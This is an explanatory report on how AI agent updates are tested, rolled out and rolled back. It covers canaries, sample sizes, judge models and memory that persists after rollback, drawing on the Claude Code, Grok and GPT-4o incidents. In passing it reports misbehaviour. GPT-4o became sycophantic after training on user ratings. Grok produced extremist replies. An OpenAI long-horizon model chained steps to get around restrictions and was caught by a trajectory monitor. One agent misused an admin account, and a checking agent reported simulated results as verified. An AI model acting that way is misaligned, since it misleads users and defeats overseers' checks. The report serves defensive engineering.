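In April, Anthropic promised to add soak periods (time in limited use before a wider release), a broader set of tests and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. It would run a wide range of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, including removing individual lines to measure their effect, and would apply changes intended for one model only to that model. More staff would use exactly the version that the public has. The company would also improve its automated code reviewer. When given the right code, the reviewer had found the reasoning bug running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

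A commenter on the Hacker News thread *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* pointed out that Anthropic had made similar promises before. After problems the previous September, it had said it would run "quality evaluations in more places", and the commenter asked why those evaluations had not caught the prompt change or the reasoning bug.

The best public evidence of follow-through concerns the system prompt. In a July 2026 interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that the prompt now has an owner who must approve every change, and that each model has its own version. The newest models get a prompt 80% shorter than before, while older ones keep the full text. Under this arrangement, a length limit written for Opus 4.7 would not have reached Opus 4.6. The team also runs two collections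 of capability tests and is adding tests for habits that annoy people, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. Wu said "We don't have complete confidence" when asked whether these tests show that a prompt change is an improvement.

Soak periods and gradual rollouts are harder to confirm. Wu described a staged release in which new features go to Anthropic's staff and some early customers, and reach the public only if enough of the staff keep using them. That works for optional features. It may miss the effects of a lower effort level or an extra line in the prompt, because people don't choose these changes and may keep using Claude Code every day while it does slightly worse work.

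Shihipar also told the audience, in reply to a question, that staff were running Claude Code on a rewritten version of Bun, the software underneath it. The question assumed that the public did not have the rewrite, but Willison later noticed that Anthropic appeared to have released it to everyone on 17 June, before the interview. This small slip suggests that even team members can lose track of how the public version differs from their own.

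When a change causes an incident, Wu said, the team adds it to a set of test cases that later versions of the code reviewer must catch. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) describes the goal as spending the least human time on review without increasing incidents or reverts (changes that engineers have to undo). In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) reports that the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled between June and September, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%.

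Those figures are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about the effect on users than they seem. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Engineers also revert only the faulty changes they notice, and in the spring they took weeks to notice two of them. paddo objects that every automated reviewer in the process is Claude. paddo's logs show that an outside reviewer, such as another company's model, can catch bugs that Claude misses. On 51 occasions a second model checked a change that Claude had passed, and on 29 of them it found a serious bug.

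Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, argues that the seller of a hosted model can alter its quality through controls the buyer can't read. A customer who finds Claude Code worse on a given day can't tell by inspecting the service whether they are in a canary group, have met a bug, or have had a run of bad answers.

### Grok and the return of old instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it began to produce antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without any prompting. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), engineers updated code upstream of Grok at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. This code ran before the model and helped to assemble its input. The update brought back old instructions that xAI had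 stopped using.

xAI staff saw the chatbot's replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the replies at about 3 PM. The shutoff worked, but xAI took at least three hours to use it after staff first saw the replies.

xAI's engineers found the cause through ablations, much as Anthropic's did. Three lines mattered. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. In a friendly thread these instructions produce a friendly reply. In a thread full of extremist posts, they led Grok to join in.

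Releasing the update to a small share of traffic for a day would very likely have revealed the problem, because the replies were shocking and public, and staff recognised them within hours. But if xAI had begun with its own employees, as many companies do, Grok might have encountered few extremist threads and behaved well, whereas a random sample of X's traffic would have included them. Even a small canary release would have done some harm, because everyone who reads a thread can see the replies that one user prompts.

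The update would also have had to go through the staged process in the first place. Nobody at xAI meant to release a new prompt, so a rule requiring a canary for every prompt change might never have applied. The file behind Cloudflare's 2025 outage similarly bypassed that company's staged releases. One remedy is to check the instructions just before they reach the model. The program can hash the fixed part of the text and compare the result with the approved version's hash. Old instructions would cause a mismatch wherever they came from.

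xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published Grok's new system prompt. Publication lets outsiders follow deliberate edits, but it would not have exposed this fault if the old lines had entered through code that the published file didn't cover.

### GPT-4o, where a limited test approved the fault

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had first tested the update on a small group of users, with good results. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident.

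OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the April update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers with several "reward signals" and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

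Before release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, asked in-house experts to talk to the model, and ran a small A/B test. The standard test results looked good, but none of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the experts said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI went with the test results over the experts' concerns and launched the model.

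The A/B test had a weakness that adding more users would not have fixed. OpenAI judges such tests partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in the test whether or not its answers had become more useful. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A user who enjoys hearing that a rash plan is brilliant may rate the answer highly and regret it a month later, after the test has ended.

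OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the next two days it watched early usage and read what users were writing, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The rollout was technically gradual, but it took about a day and the fault took about three days to become clear, so everyone had the model before the company understood the problem.

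A rollout spread over two weeks would probably not have helped if OpenAI had relied only on the measurements it was using, since each new group would have given the model good ratings and the company would have continued. But even 1% of ChatGPT's users was about five million people a week, enough for some to post examples of absurd flattery. Complaints like these alerted OpenAI over the weekend. A slow rollout might then have spared most other users, provided that someone read the complaints and was willing to let them overrule the ratings; OpenAI had just declined to let its own experts overrule them.

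OpenAI reversed the change in two stages. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm because it altered only the text that the model receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old model back overnight and paying users later on Tuesday. Replacing the model behind a service of this size is evidently slower than an ordinary web rollback. The prompt change was a useful stopgap, but it was also a new, hurried edit to the instructions of a model that was already misbehaving.

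OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before future launches and to letting doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try a model early and give feedback. Feedback from these volunteers may reveal little about how a model affects people in distress, who are among those sycophancy can harm most. The commitment to let doubts block a launch addresses the failure more directly, because people who had used the model at length had already warned OpenAI, but it had no rule requiring it to take the warning into account.

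## What should be monitored in a limited release, and how many runs does it take?

OpenAI approved a faulty version of GPT-4o because its small test measured how much people liked the answers. A company that gives a new agent to a few customers needs measurements that would reveal a harmful change, and enough runs to distinguish its effect from chance. A run is one task from start to finish, such as a conversation with the shop's support agent.

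### Outcomes and behaviour

The most direct measurements are outcomes, such as how often the agent fails at its task, hands the customer to an employee, or draws a complaint. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Aman Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nubank watches four such figures when it releases a new version of a support agent: the error rate, the rate of transfers to human staff, the self-service rate (the share of cases that customers finish without a person's help), and a satisfaction score from a survey after the conversation. The satisfaction score is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not.

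A team has to read these figures together. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can usually raise satisfaction by giving up some self-service. If the agent sends every hard case and frustrated customer to an employee, it keeps only the easy conversations and its satisfaction score goes up. A team that judged the canary on satisfaction alone would count this as an improvement.

Behaviour is quicker to measure than outcomes, because a program can track tool calls, refused calls, repeated calls and cost while the agent is still working. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, treats a jump in refused permissions or unusual tool use as an early sign of trouble, whereas incident reports come afterwards. Suppose a new prompt leads the support agent to request refunds above its limit. The harness blocks them, so the outcomes look normal, but the count of refused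 calls rises within the hour.

Measuring an agent's behaviour can also provide more information per run than a pass-or-fail result. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reduces each run to a short list of numbers describing the tools used, the depth of reasoning and the structure of the output, then compares these lists between versions. In the paper's experiments, this method had an 86% chance of detecting a change in behaviour that pass-or-fail testing had no chance of detecting. However, it would also flag improvements, such as a prompt that makes the agent check the order before it promises a refund.

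Scoring individual steps helps to locate a fault. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a pilot in which someone replaced a structured instruction in a customer-service agent's prompt with free-form text. The agent then passed significantly worse values to its account-lookup tool, which harmed later steps, and the team restored the old prompt within hours. In simulated updates, 88% of the step-scoring tool's alarms were correct, and it caught 94% of the regressions (changes that made the agent worse). In the live pilot, 8 of its 23 alarms were genuine, 12 were borderline and 3 were false, so a team using such a tool should expect to spend much of its time on borderline cases.

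An average over all runs can hide a fault that affects one kind of request, as happened with Claude Code's idle sessions. A single failed case may be due to chance. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on regression testing, therefore follows earlier work in tracking "slices", groups of related cases on which a model should do uniformly well or badly. For the shop, refunds on damaged goods and changes of address would be sensible slices.

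### Reading whole trajectories

Some failures are visible only when someone reads the whole run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which no single step looks like a typical model error. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the administrator account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

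Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before the symptom appeared. In 68 of the runs, evidence against the error was present before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. In one case, an agent checking the work noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the result as verified.

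The researchers judged that an independent reviewer who read the neglected evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of the runs. They didn't test this by adding reviewers, and a language model did the annotation, which no human checked. Every run in the sample had failed, so the study also can't show how often such a reviewer would raise a false alarm about a good run.

OpenAI adopted this kind of review after a limited release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built to work alone for long periods, then paused access because the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed. The existing controls approved or blocked one action at a time, so the model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable and still reach a result that nobody would have approved.

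OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. In replays of a small set of past cases, the monitor caught considerably more misaligned actions than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because OpenAI gives no figures and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. The first version also interrupted people too often, and OpenAI has been tuning the monitor since restoring limited access.

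A support conversation is much shorter than these runs, so the shop could have people read a random sample of complete trajectories from each version. Employees can't read thousands a week, so larger releases usually rely on a second model, called a judge, to score them. One measure Gupta recommends for a prompt canary is how often the agent makes things up, and measuring that also requires a person or a model to read the answers.

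### Recording the configuration with every trace

A canary compares two groups of runs, so each trace has to show which configuration produced it. Otherwise the team can't tell which version a late complaint is about. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* lists the minimum contents of a trace, including the versions of the model, prompt, tool code and policy, every tool call with its arguments and permission checks, and any approval or takeover by a person.

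The team also needs traces from the old version over the same hours. Shamieh, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the monitoring company Datadog explain in *Designing feedback loops for progressive delivery* that an outage at a cloud provider can affect several rollouts at once. Comparing the new version with last week's traces would make the outage look like a fault in the new version, but comparing it with today's traces from customers on the old version would not.

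The new version has to stay the same while the team measures it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* says that an agent should not be able to modify itself during a canary, because the team would then be observing a different version from the one that passed the earlier tests. The shop can freeze the prompt, model and tools, but the agent's notes on each account will keep changing. The shop can at least record which version wrote each note.

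### Testing without exposing customers

A team can learn a lot about a new version before any customer depends on it. The methods differ mainly in where the requests come from and what happens when the agent tries to act.

| Method | Source of the requests | What happens when the agent requests a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recordings of earlier runs | The recording supplies the old result |
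| Simulation | A model that plays the customer | A mock tool returns an invented result |
| Shadow run | Live customers, who see only the old version's replies | The harness blocks the refund |
| Canary release | Live customers in the test group | The shop pays the customer |

Replay is suited to testing for faults that the team has already seen. An ordinary rerun is a poor test because the same test may pass once and fail the next time with no change to the agent (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records everything in a run that could vary, such as the model's replies and the tools' results. An engineer then chooses which parts to take from the recording and which to run live with new code. On six recorded failures, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code every time. The benchmark was small and used simulated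 model replies, but the method turns an incident into a test that a team can run on every later change.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of such cases and the system's most important tasks, and running it whenever the model, prompt, search settings or underlying documents change. The comparison checks for new factual errors or weaker refusals and ignores changes in wording, which are expected. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a similar process for coding agents, in which a program compares each new version with a reference version and notifies the maintainers of any significant drop.

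A recording contains no reply to a request that the old version never made. If the new prompt leads the agent to ask for a photograph of the kettle, the recorded customer can't send one. Simulation avoids this problem by having a model play the customer.

In a shadow run, the old version serves the customer while the new one works on the same live messages, and the harness blocks any action by the new version that would change a record or send a message. The shop can see which refunds the new version would have paid, what it would have cost and how often it would have broken a rule. But customers never read the new version's replies, so the shop can't learn how they would have reacted. After a few messages, what the customer writes also stops fitting the new version's replies, because the customer is answering the old one. The harness must also return some result for a blocked refund. If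 it reports success, the new version continues as if the refund had been paid. If it reports a refusal, the new version may apologise and call for an employee, which it would not do in service.

Of these tests, therefore, only a canary shows the full consequences, and it exposes some customers to them. For agents that can change records or start outside processes, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that shadow runs or human approval may be more appropriate than live execution. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends using the methods in order of increasing risk: replay, simulation, a sandbox, shadow runs and finally a canary with fast rollback.

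### Nubank's evaluation-guided rollout

Nubank's process, which *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* classes as evaluation-guided rollout, combines several of these methods. Judge models score a new version on real or simulated conversations, and the version goes live only if it scores at least as well as the current one. In the bank's main example, an agent that answers questions about card deliveries, each version started with 1% of traffic and later received larger shares.

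Nubank tried ten versions of this agent. By the end, satisfaction was 37 points higher than with the original system, and self-service was 29 points higher. Much of the gain probably came from new abilities such as reissuing a card, since the original could only search help pages and transfer the customer to a person. Offline scores also predicted live ones, which is the more useful result for a release team. Versions with fewer failures in the offline tests had higher satisfaction, and one that barely improved offline also barely improved in service. However, Nubank used the offline scores to discard unpromising versions before release, so nobody knows whether some of those would have done well.

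The process also revealed that GPT-4.1 looked up a customer's details before answering even when the prompt didn't ask it to, but GPT-5 often did not. Nubank added an instruction requiring the lookup, and the GPT-5 version then did better than the old version in live use. Switching models with a flag and leaving the prompt unchanged would have released the fault.

A follow-up paper, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), describes how Nubank now tests new versions on simulated customers. These customers don't fully match real ones. In 89% of real conversations the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with only 22% of simulated conversations. Across four versions that Nubank had already released, the simulation ranked the best and worst correctly but swapped the middle two. Four versions are too few to show how reliable the ranking is.

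The simulation was still useful as a filter. Nubank tried 29 combinations of model and settings in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, which no company could reasonably have done on customers. The tests exposed failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to interpret them. The model that Nubank chose then raised self-service by 8.8 percentage points in a live test. Alcobaça and colleagues note that mock tools replaced the ones that change records, so the tests did not cover the real systems behind those tools, lasting state or side effects.

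### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and fails in 4% of them. The shop gives a new prompt to 5% of conversations, or 500 a day, and wants to know whether the failure rate has risen to 6%. Chance alone will make the two groups differ a little. The usual convention accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good (the significance level) and asks for an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). The number of runs needed in each group is then approximately

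n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. For a rise from 4% to 6%, the bracket is 0.0384 + 0.0564 = 0.0948 and the divisor is 0.02² = 0.0004, which gives about 1,860 runs. The canary collects them in four days.

The size of the difference affects the number of runs most because the formula squares it. For a rise from 4% to 4.08%, the divisor falls to 0.0008² = 0.00000064 and the formula gives about 950,000 runs. At 500 runs a day, that would take about five years.

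Gupta's talk recommends blocking a new prompt if its error rate rises "more than two percent over baseline" at a 5% rollout. With a baseline of 4%, this could mean a rise of two percentage points (above 6%) or a relative rise of 2% (above 4.08%). The shop could test for the first in a working week, but the second would take so long to test that the shop would replace the prompt, and probably the model, many times before the result arrived. A team that automates this rule has to specify which rise it means.

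Even then, comparing the observed rate with a threshold often leads to the wrong decision. If the shop checks the relative version after one day, more than 4.08% of 500 runs means at least 21 failures, and an agent whose true rate is still 4% will have that many on about 44% of days. The version in percentage points gives a false alarm on only about 1% of days, but it lets through a prompt that fails 6% of the time on slightly more than half of them. Collecting more runs doesn't fix this, because a prompt whose true rate equals the threshold will still fall below it about half the time. With 1,860 runs per group, the significance test would instead block the prompt at an observed rise of about 1.4 percentage points.

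The formula assumes groups of equal size, but the shop can compare the canary with all 9,500 daily conversations on the old prompt, which cuts the canary's share to about 1,150 runs. Shadow runs help more, because both versions handle the same requests and differences between requests cancel out. If both versions fail on 3% of requests, only the old one fails on another 1%, and only the new one fails on another 3%, about 780 requests are enough to detect the same rise from 4% to 6%. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows on data from a video-streaming canary that statistically adjusting for other recorded variables also shortens the test.

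A smaller rollout takes longer. If the shop started with 1% of traffic, as Nubank does, it would collect 100 canary runs a day and need almost three weeks to get enough.

Surveys slow a test further because few customers answer them. In one of Nubank's live tests, the self-service result used about 27,800 conversations, while the satisfaction result used about 2,000 survey responses. When the bank later changed the model, satisfaction fell by 1.2 points, which Alcobaça and colleagues report as no significant change. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 4.0 points to a rise of 1.6, so the result was compatible with a noticeable loss of satisfaction. To rule out such a loss, a team has to decide beforehand how large a fall it will tolerate and run the test until the interval excludes a fall of that size.

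### Harm too rare for a canary

Some mistakes, such as sending one customer's address to another, are so serious that the shop cares about them even at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A four-day canary of 2,000 runs has an 82% chance of containing no example of a fault that rare, so a clean canary is only weak evidence that the fault is absent.

If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs would be 0.9999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n reaches about 30,000, so a team that sees 30,000 clean runs can put the rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The shop's canary would need 60 days to complete that many runs. If one case occurred, the team would need about 47,000 runs in total for the same confidence.

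Few teams can wait that long for each prompt change, and the mistakes would reach customers in the meantime. Simulated and shadow runs are an easier way to look for rare faults, especially if the team chooses requests that are likely to provoke them. But the fault rate on those requests can't be taken as the rate in service. For the worst outcomes, it makes more sense to have code block the action, so that safety doesn't depend on measuring a very low fault rate.

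### Checking the results early

Engineers will look at the results of a four-day canary before it ends. If the shop runs an ordinary significance test every evening and stops at the first alarming result, each extra test raises the risk of a false alarm. At the 5% level, that risk is about 13% with four tests and about 25% with twenty. Repeatedly checking for good news is also risky, because an engineer may release a worse version that happened to look better one evening.

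Sequential tests allow for this. The oldest kind keeps a running score of how much better a rate of 6% explains the results than a rate of 4%. Each failure multiplies the score by 0.06 ÷ 0.04 = 1.5, and each success multiplies it by 0.94 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.98. The team blocks the prompt if the score reaches 16, accepts it if the score falls to 0.21, and otherwise continues. These limits keep the risks close to 5% for a false alarm and 20% for a missed regression, however often anyone looks. Seven failures in a row would be enough to stop the release, and a prompt that failed 20% of the time would last about 45 runs on average. (This simple form assumes that the old version's rate is known to be 4%.)

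Netflix uses sequential tests for ordinary software. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that these tests let a program monitor a canary release continuously and stop it automatically while still controlling the rate of false alarms. Bhardwaj applied the oldest kind of sequential test to agents and needed 78% fewer trials than a test with a fixed number of trials.

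The saving matters because agent runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that testing 50 scenarios 100 times each, at $5 to $15 a run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for every change. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each, so they were much simpler than the runs in that estimate, and the saving on complex tasks may be different. Bhardwaj also adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. Inconclusive results are common when there are few runs, so a release process needs a rule for them, such as keeping the old version.

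Running fewer test questions also saves money. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) estimates an agent's full benchmark score from a partial run and the results of earlier versions. The paper measures how accurately this method reproduces scores and rankings, but not how often a release team using the estimates would make the wrong decision.

### Related runs and late complaints

These calculations assume that runs are independent, but conversations with the same customer are not, because an unusual order or a false account note can spoil several in a row. If each customer has five conversations and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the number of runs needed grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, from 1,860 to about 3,350.

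The groups can also affect each other's results through the account notes. If the new version writes down a false discount and the old version later grants it, the shop will record the failure against the old version. The shop can prevent most of this by assigning each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version, and it should then count each customer as one unit of evidence. Netflix's canaries similarly treat the device as the unit. A fault in a shared system, such as a slow order database, can still affect hundreds of customers at once.

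Late complaints are a more basic problem, because no formula can account for harm that nobody has reported. Some customers, for example, first notice a wrong refund on a monthly statement. Gupta's targets for time to mitigation don't help, since that time is measured only from when someone notices the problem. The shop could keep the canary small until its first customers have received a statement, and compare complaints from both groups after the same length of time. An employee could find mistakes sooner by checking a random sample of each version's refunds against the orders every day.

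### When the evaluator is wrong

A judge that makes mistakes makes regressions harder to detect. Nubank's employees labelled past conversations by hand, and the bank tuned its judges to agree with them. The judge that looks for failures in reissuing cards reached 82% accuracy. Suppose a judge is right about 82% of good runs and 82% of bad ones. If the true failure rate is 4%, it will flag 20.6% of runs, mostly false alarms. If the true rate rises to 6%, it will flag 21.8%. The measured rise is about 1.3 points instead of two, and the false alarms add noise, so detecting it takes about 16,000 runs per group instead of 1,860.

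Agreement between judge models is weak evidence that their verdicts are correct, because models can share a mistake. This limits what can be concluded from Nubank's tuning, after which different models gave much more consistent verdicts on the same conversations. Human labels are a better check if there are enough of them, but one of the bank's judges scored 89% on a test set of only about 27 conversations.

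A judge that scores the new version too highly is more dangerous than one that makes random mistakes, which affect both versions equally. This bias can arise, for example, when the new prompt produces the confident, tidy answers that the judge tends to rate highly. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* reports a November 2026 simulation of this problem, which used random numbers with known properties instead of a real agent. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns considered ten proposed changes, each equally likely to be good or harmful. A good change raised the true score by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10. An evaluator then scored the changes with a fixed upward bias.

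The naive rule accepted a change if the evaluator's scores gave strong statistical evidence of an improvement of at least 0.05. With an optimism of 0.25, a harmful change appeared to raise the score by 0.15, and the rule accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful change by chance, so the rule probably accepted a harmful change in every campaign that had one. The result was the same with 5,000 scored tasks per change and with 80,000, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the evaluator's optimism.

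The paper's own rule adds a calibration step. For each proposed change, the everyday evaluator and a more trustworthy procedure, such as a panel of people, both score a second sample of tasks. The rule estimates how much the evaluator overrates the change, then subtracts a cautious upper end of that estimate from the apparent improvement. It accepted no harmful changes in any of the 3,000 campaigns.

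This result follows largely from arithmetic. When the evaluator's optimism was 0.10, a harmful change appeared to have no effect, and the naive rule rejected it too. The simulation shows how an optimistic evaluator can make a careful statistical test fail, but not how often real judges are optimistic enough to do so.

The protection also requires many scored tasks. With 5,000 tasks in each sample, the calibrated rule accepted only 53% to 76% of the good changes, and it needed 20,000 to accept them all. For a typical case, the paper's planning formula calls for about 85,000 scored tasks for a single measurement of the first change, and the trustworthy procedure must also score most of them. No company could pay people to read that many conversations for every new prompt. Nubank calibrates its standing judges against human labels and reuses them for later versions, which is affordable, but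 the judges could overrate a new version because of its style. A reasonable compromise would be to have people score a few hundred conversations from each canary and check whether the judge now overrates the new version relative to the old one.

The calibration conversations have to resemble the ones the judge will score. In another test, the simulated evaluator's scores were too high by only 0.05 on the calibration tasks but by 0.25 on the tasks that decided the outcome. The calibrated rule then accepted harmful changes in all 3,000 campaigns.

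## Does restoring the old configuration restore the old behaviour?

A canary protects customers only if the shop can go back to the old version when the results are bad. But as the example of the false lifetime discounts showed, an agent restored to its old prompt may still act on notes that the withdrawn version wrote.

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring an agent's original self-description restores its old behaviour. The agent began with a written self-description containing instructions to be careful and admit uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one containing instructions to give quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories while it dealt with users who preferred speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. The agent answered five difficult questions, such as how to handle a suspicious payment, and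 a second model scored how strongly its answers showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 with the original description, 7.0 with the edited one and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the change remained ((5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68).

This was a small pilot on one model, and Tallam didn't let the careful agent collect memories from the same users for comparison. That agent might have stored the same preference for speed and become just as decisive without the edited description. The experiment suggests that memory can outweigh a restored prompt, but it can't show how much of the 68% came from the edit.

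### What rollback reaches

Suppose the shop replaces version 12 of its support agent with version 11.

| Where version 12 leaves traces | What restoring version 11 changes | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in progress | The instructions on the next pass, if the program rereads them | Version 12's earlier replies and promises |
| Long-term memory | How the agent writes new notes | Existing notes, and summaries based on them |
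| Caches | Which stored replies the program looks for, if it files them by version | Replies filed without a version |
| Files and records | The instructions and code that read them | Records in a format that version 11 may misread |
| Outside tool servers | The tool settings that the shop controls | The software the provider is now running |
| Withdrawn models | The model's name in the settings | The model is still unavailable |

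If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the shop has to run version 11's prompt on a substitute, and that combination is a new configuration. Nubank found with GPT-5 that another model can behave differently under the same prompt, so the shop should test a substitute before the supplier withdraws the old model, so it can compare the two.

Outside tools can change between the release and the rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describes a safeguard that ties each permission to one signed version of a tool's definition. If the provider changes the definition, the permission lapses. This keeps the restored agent from using an altered tool, but it could also leave the shop unable to issue refunds during an incident.

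Format changes need preparation before the release. Suppose version 11 records a discount as a sentence, while version 12 stores the amount and the expiry date in separate fields. An ordinary program would often fail with an error on an unfamiliar record, but a language model will usually interpret it somehow. After a rollback, version 11 might therefore overlook the expiry date and treat the discount as permanent. The shop can avoid this by having version 12 write both forms for as long as the shop might need to return to version 11. It must then keep the two forms consistent and remove the old one in a later release.

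### A mistaken refund policy in customer memory

Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, but a typo in version 12's prompt changes the return period to 90 days. The shop gives version 12 to 5% of customers on Tuesday morning. By 15:00, when a manager notices the error, version 12 has handled 300 conversations and written notes in 200 accounts. Forty of those accounts contain the note "Customer may return items within 90 days." The shop restores version 11 immediately.

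On Wednesday one of those 40 customers asks to return a kettle that arrived 60 days ago. The harness combines version 11's prompt, the account notes and the customer's message. Version 11 tells the agent to honour agreements in the notes, which is normally sensible because an employee may have promised something. The model reads the 90-day note and requests a £38 refund.

Whether the agent follows such a note probably depends on what else is in its instructions. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave nine models a withdrawn policy and its replacement, both retrieved from memory. When the prompt had no rule about an action that the withdrawn policy allowed, the models took that action in 81% of trials. When the prompt explicitly forbade the action, they took it in 13%. The two groups of trials used different scenarios, so the gap doesn't measure the effect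 of the rule alone. Still, the shop would be wise to state the 30-day limit in the prompt itself.

Across all scenarios, the models took the unsafe action in 43% of trials. Telling them to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. When the memory system withheld withdrawn policies from the models, they took the unsafe action in none of 1,620 trials. One of the two memory systems tested returned withdrawn policies by default, and the other did so only after the researchers turned off its filter.

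The filter works only if something has marked the old policy as withdrawn. Shen and colleagues also gave five memory systems the replacement policies as ordinary text and left them to mark the old ones. Three systems marked none of the nine old policies, one marked four and another marked six. If the shop only adds a note that the 90-day policy was wrong, the old note may stay in use alongside the new one.

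### Tagging the notes

The shop can find version 12's notes if each one includes the ID of the configuration that wrote it. The memory tool can then withhold them all until someone has checked them. This would hide the notes in 200 accounts to remove 40 mistakes, so the agent would temporarily lose correct information such as a new delivery address. Searching for "90 days" would narrow the list but miss mistakes worded differently.

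Tags also miss copies. If version 11 summarises an account on Wednesday, the summary may repeat the 90-day policy under version 11's tag. To trace the copy, the program has to record which notes the agent had read when it wrote each new one. Ding and colleagues list other places where a deleted fact can survive, including raw logs, cached prompts and embeddings (numerical versions of text that a program uses for searching).

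Even after every copy of a faulty policy is gone, the agent may work it out again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. An agent follows a faulty rule, stores a record of what it did, and later infers the rule from the record. If a customer's history shows refunds at 45, 60 and 80 days, the agent could conclude that this customer has a longer return period. The only direct evidence for this loop is associations between earlier and later rules. The researchers propose keeping records of past tasks but discarding any rule the agent infers from them once the current task ends. In their tests, this design had a higher overall success rate and needed fewer model calls than designs that stored the rules. The shop could likewise have its agent store facts about orders but take policies only from the policy documents.

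In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a repair that uses records of what each of an agent's steps depended on. Once someone has identified the faulty notes, a program deletes them and traces the claims, tool calls and later notes that relied on them. It keeps anything that has other support and reruns only the steps that affect the final answer. In 150 constructed cases from shopping, travel and customer support, this produced a correct answer 85% of the time, compared with 41% for erasing the whole memory and 34% for deleting every note the agent had retrieved.

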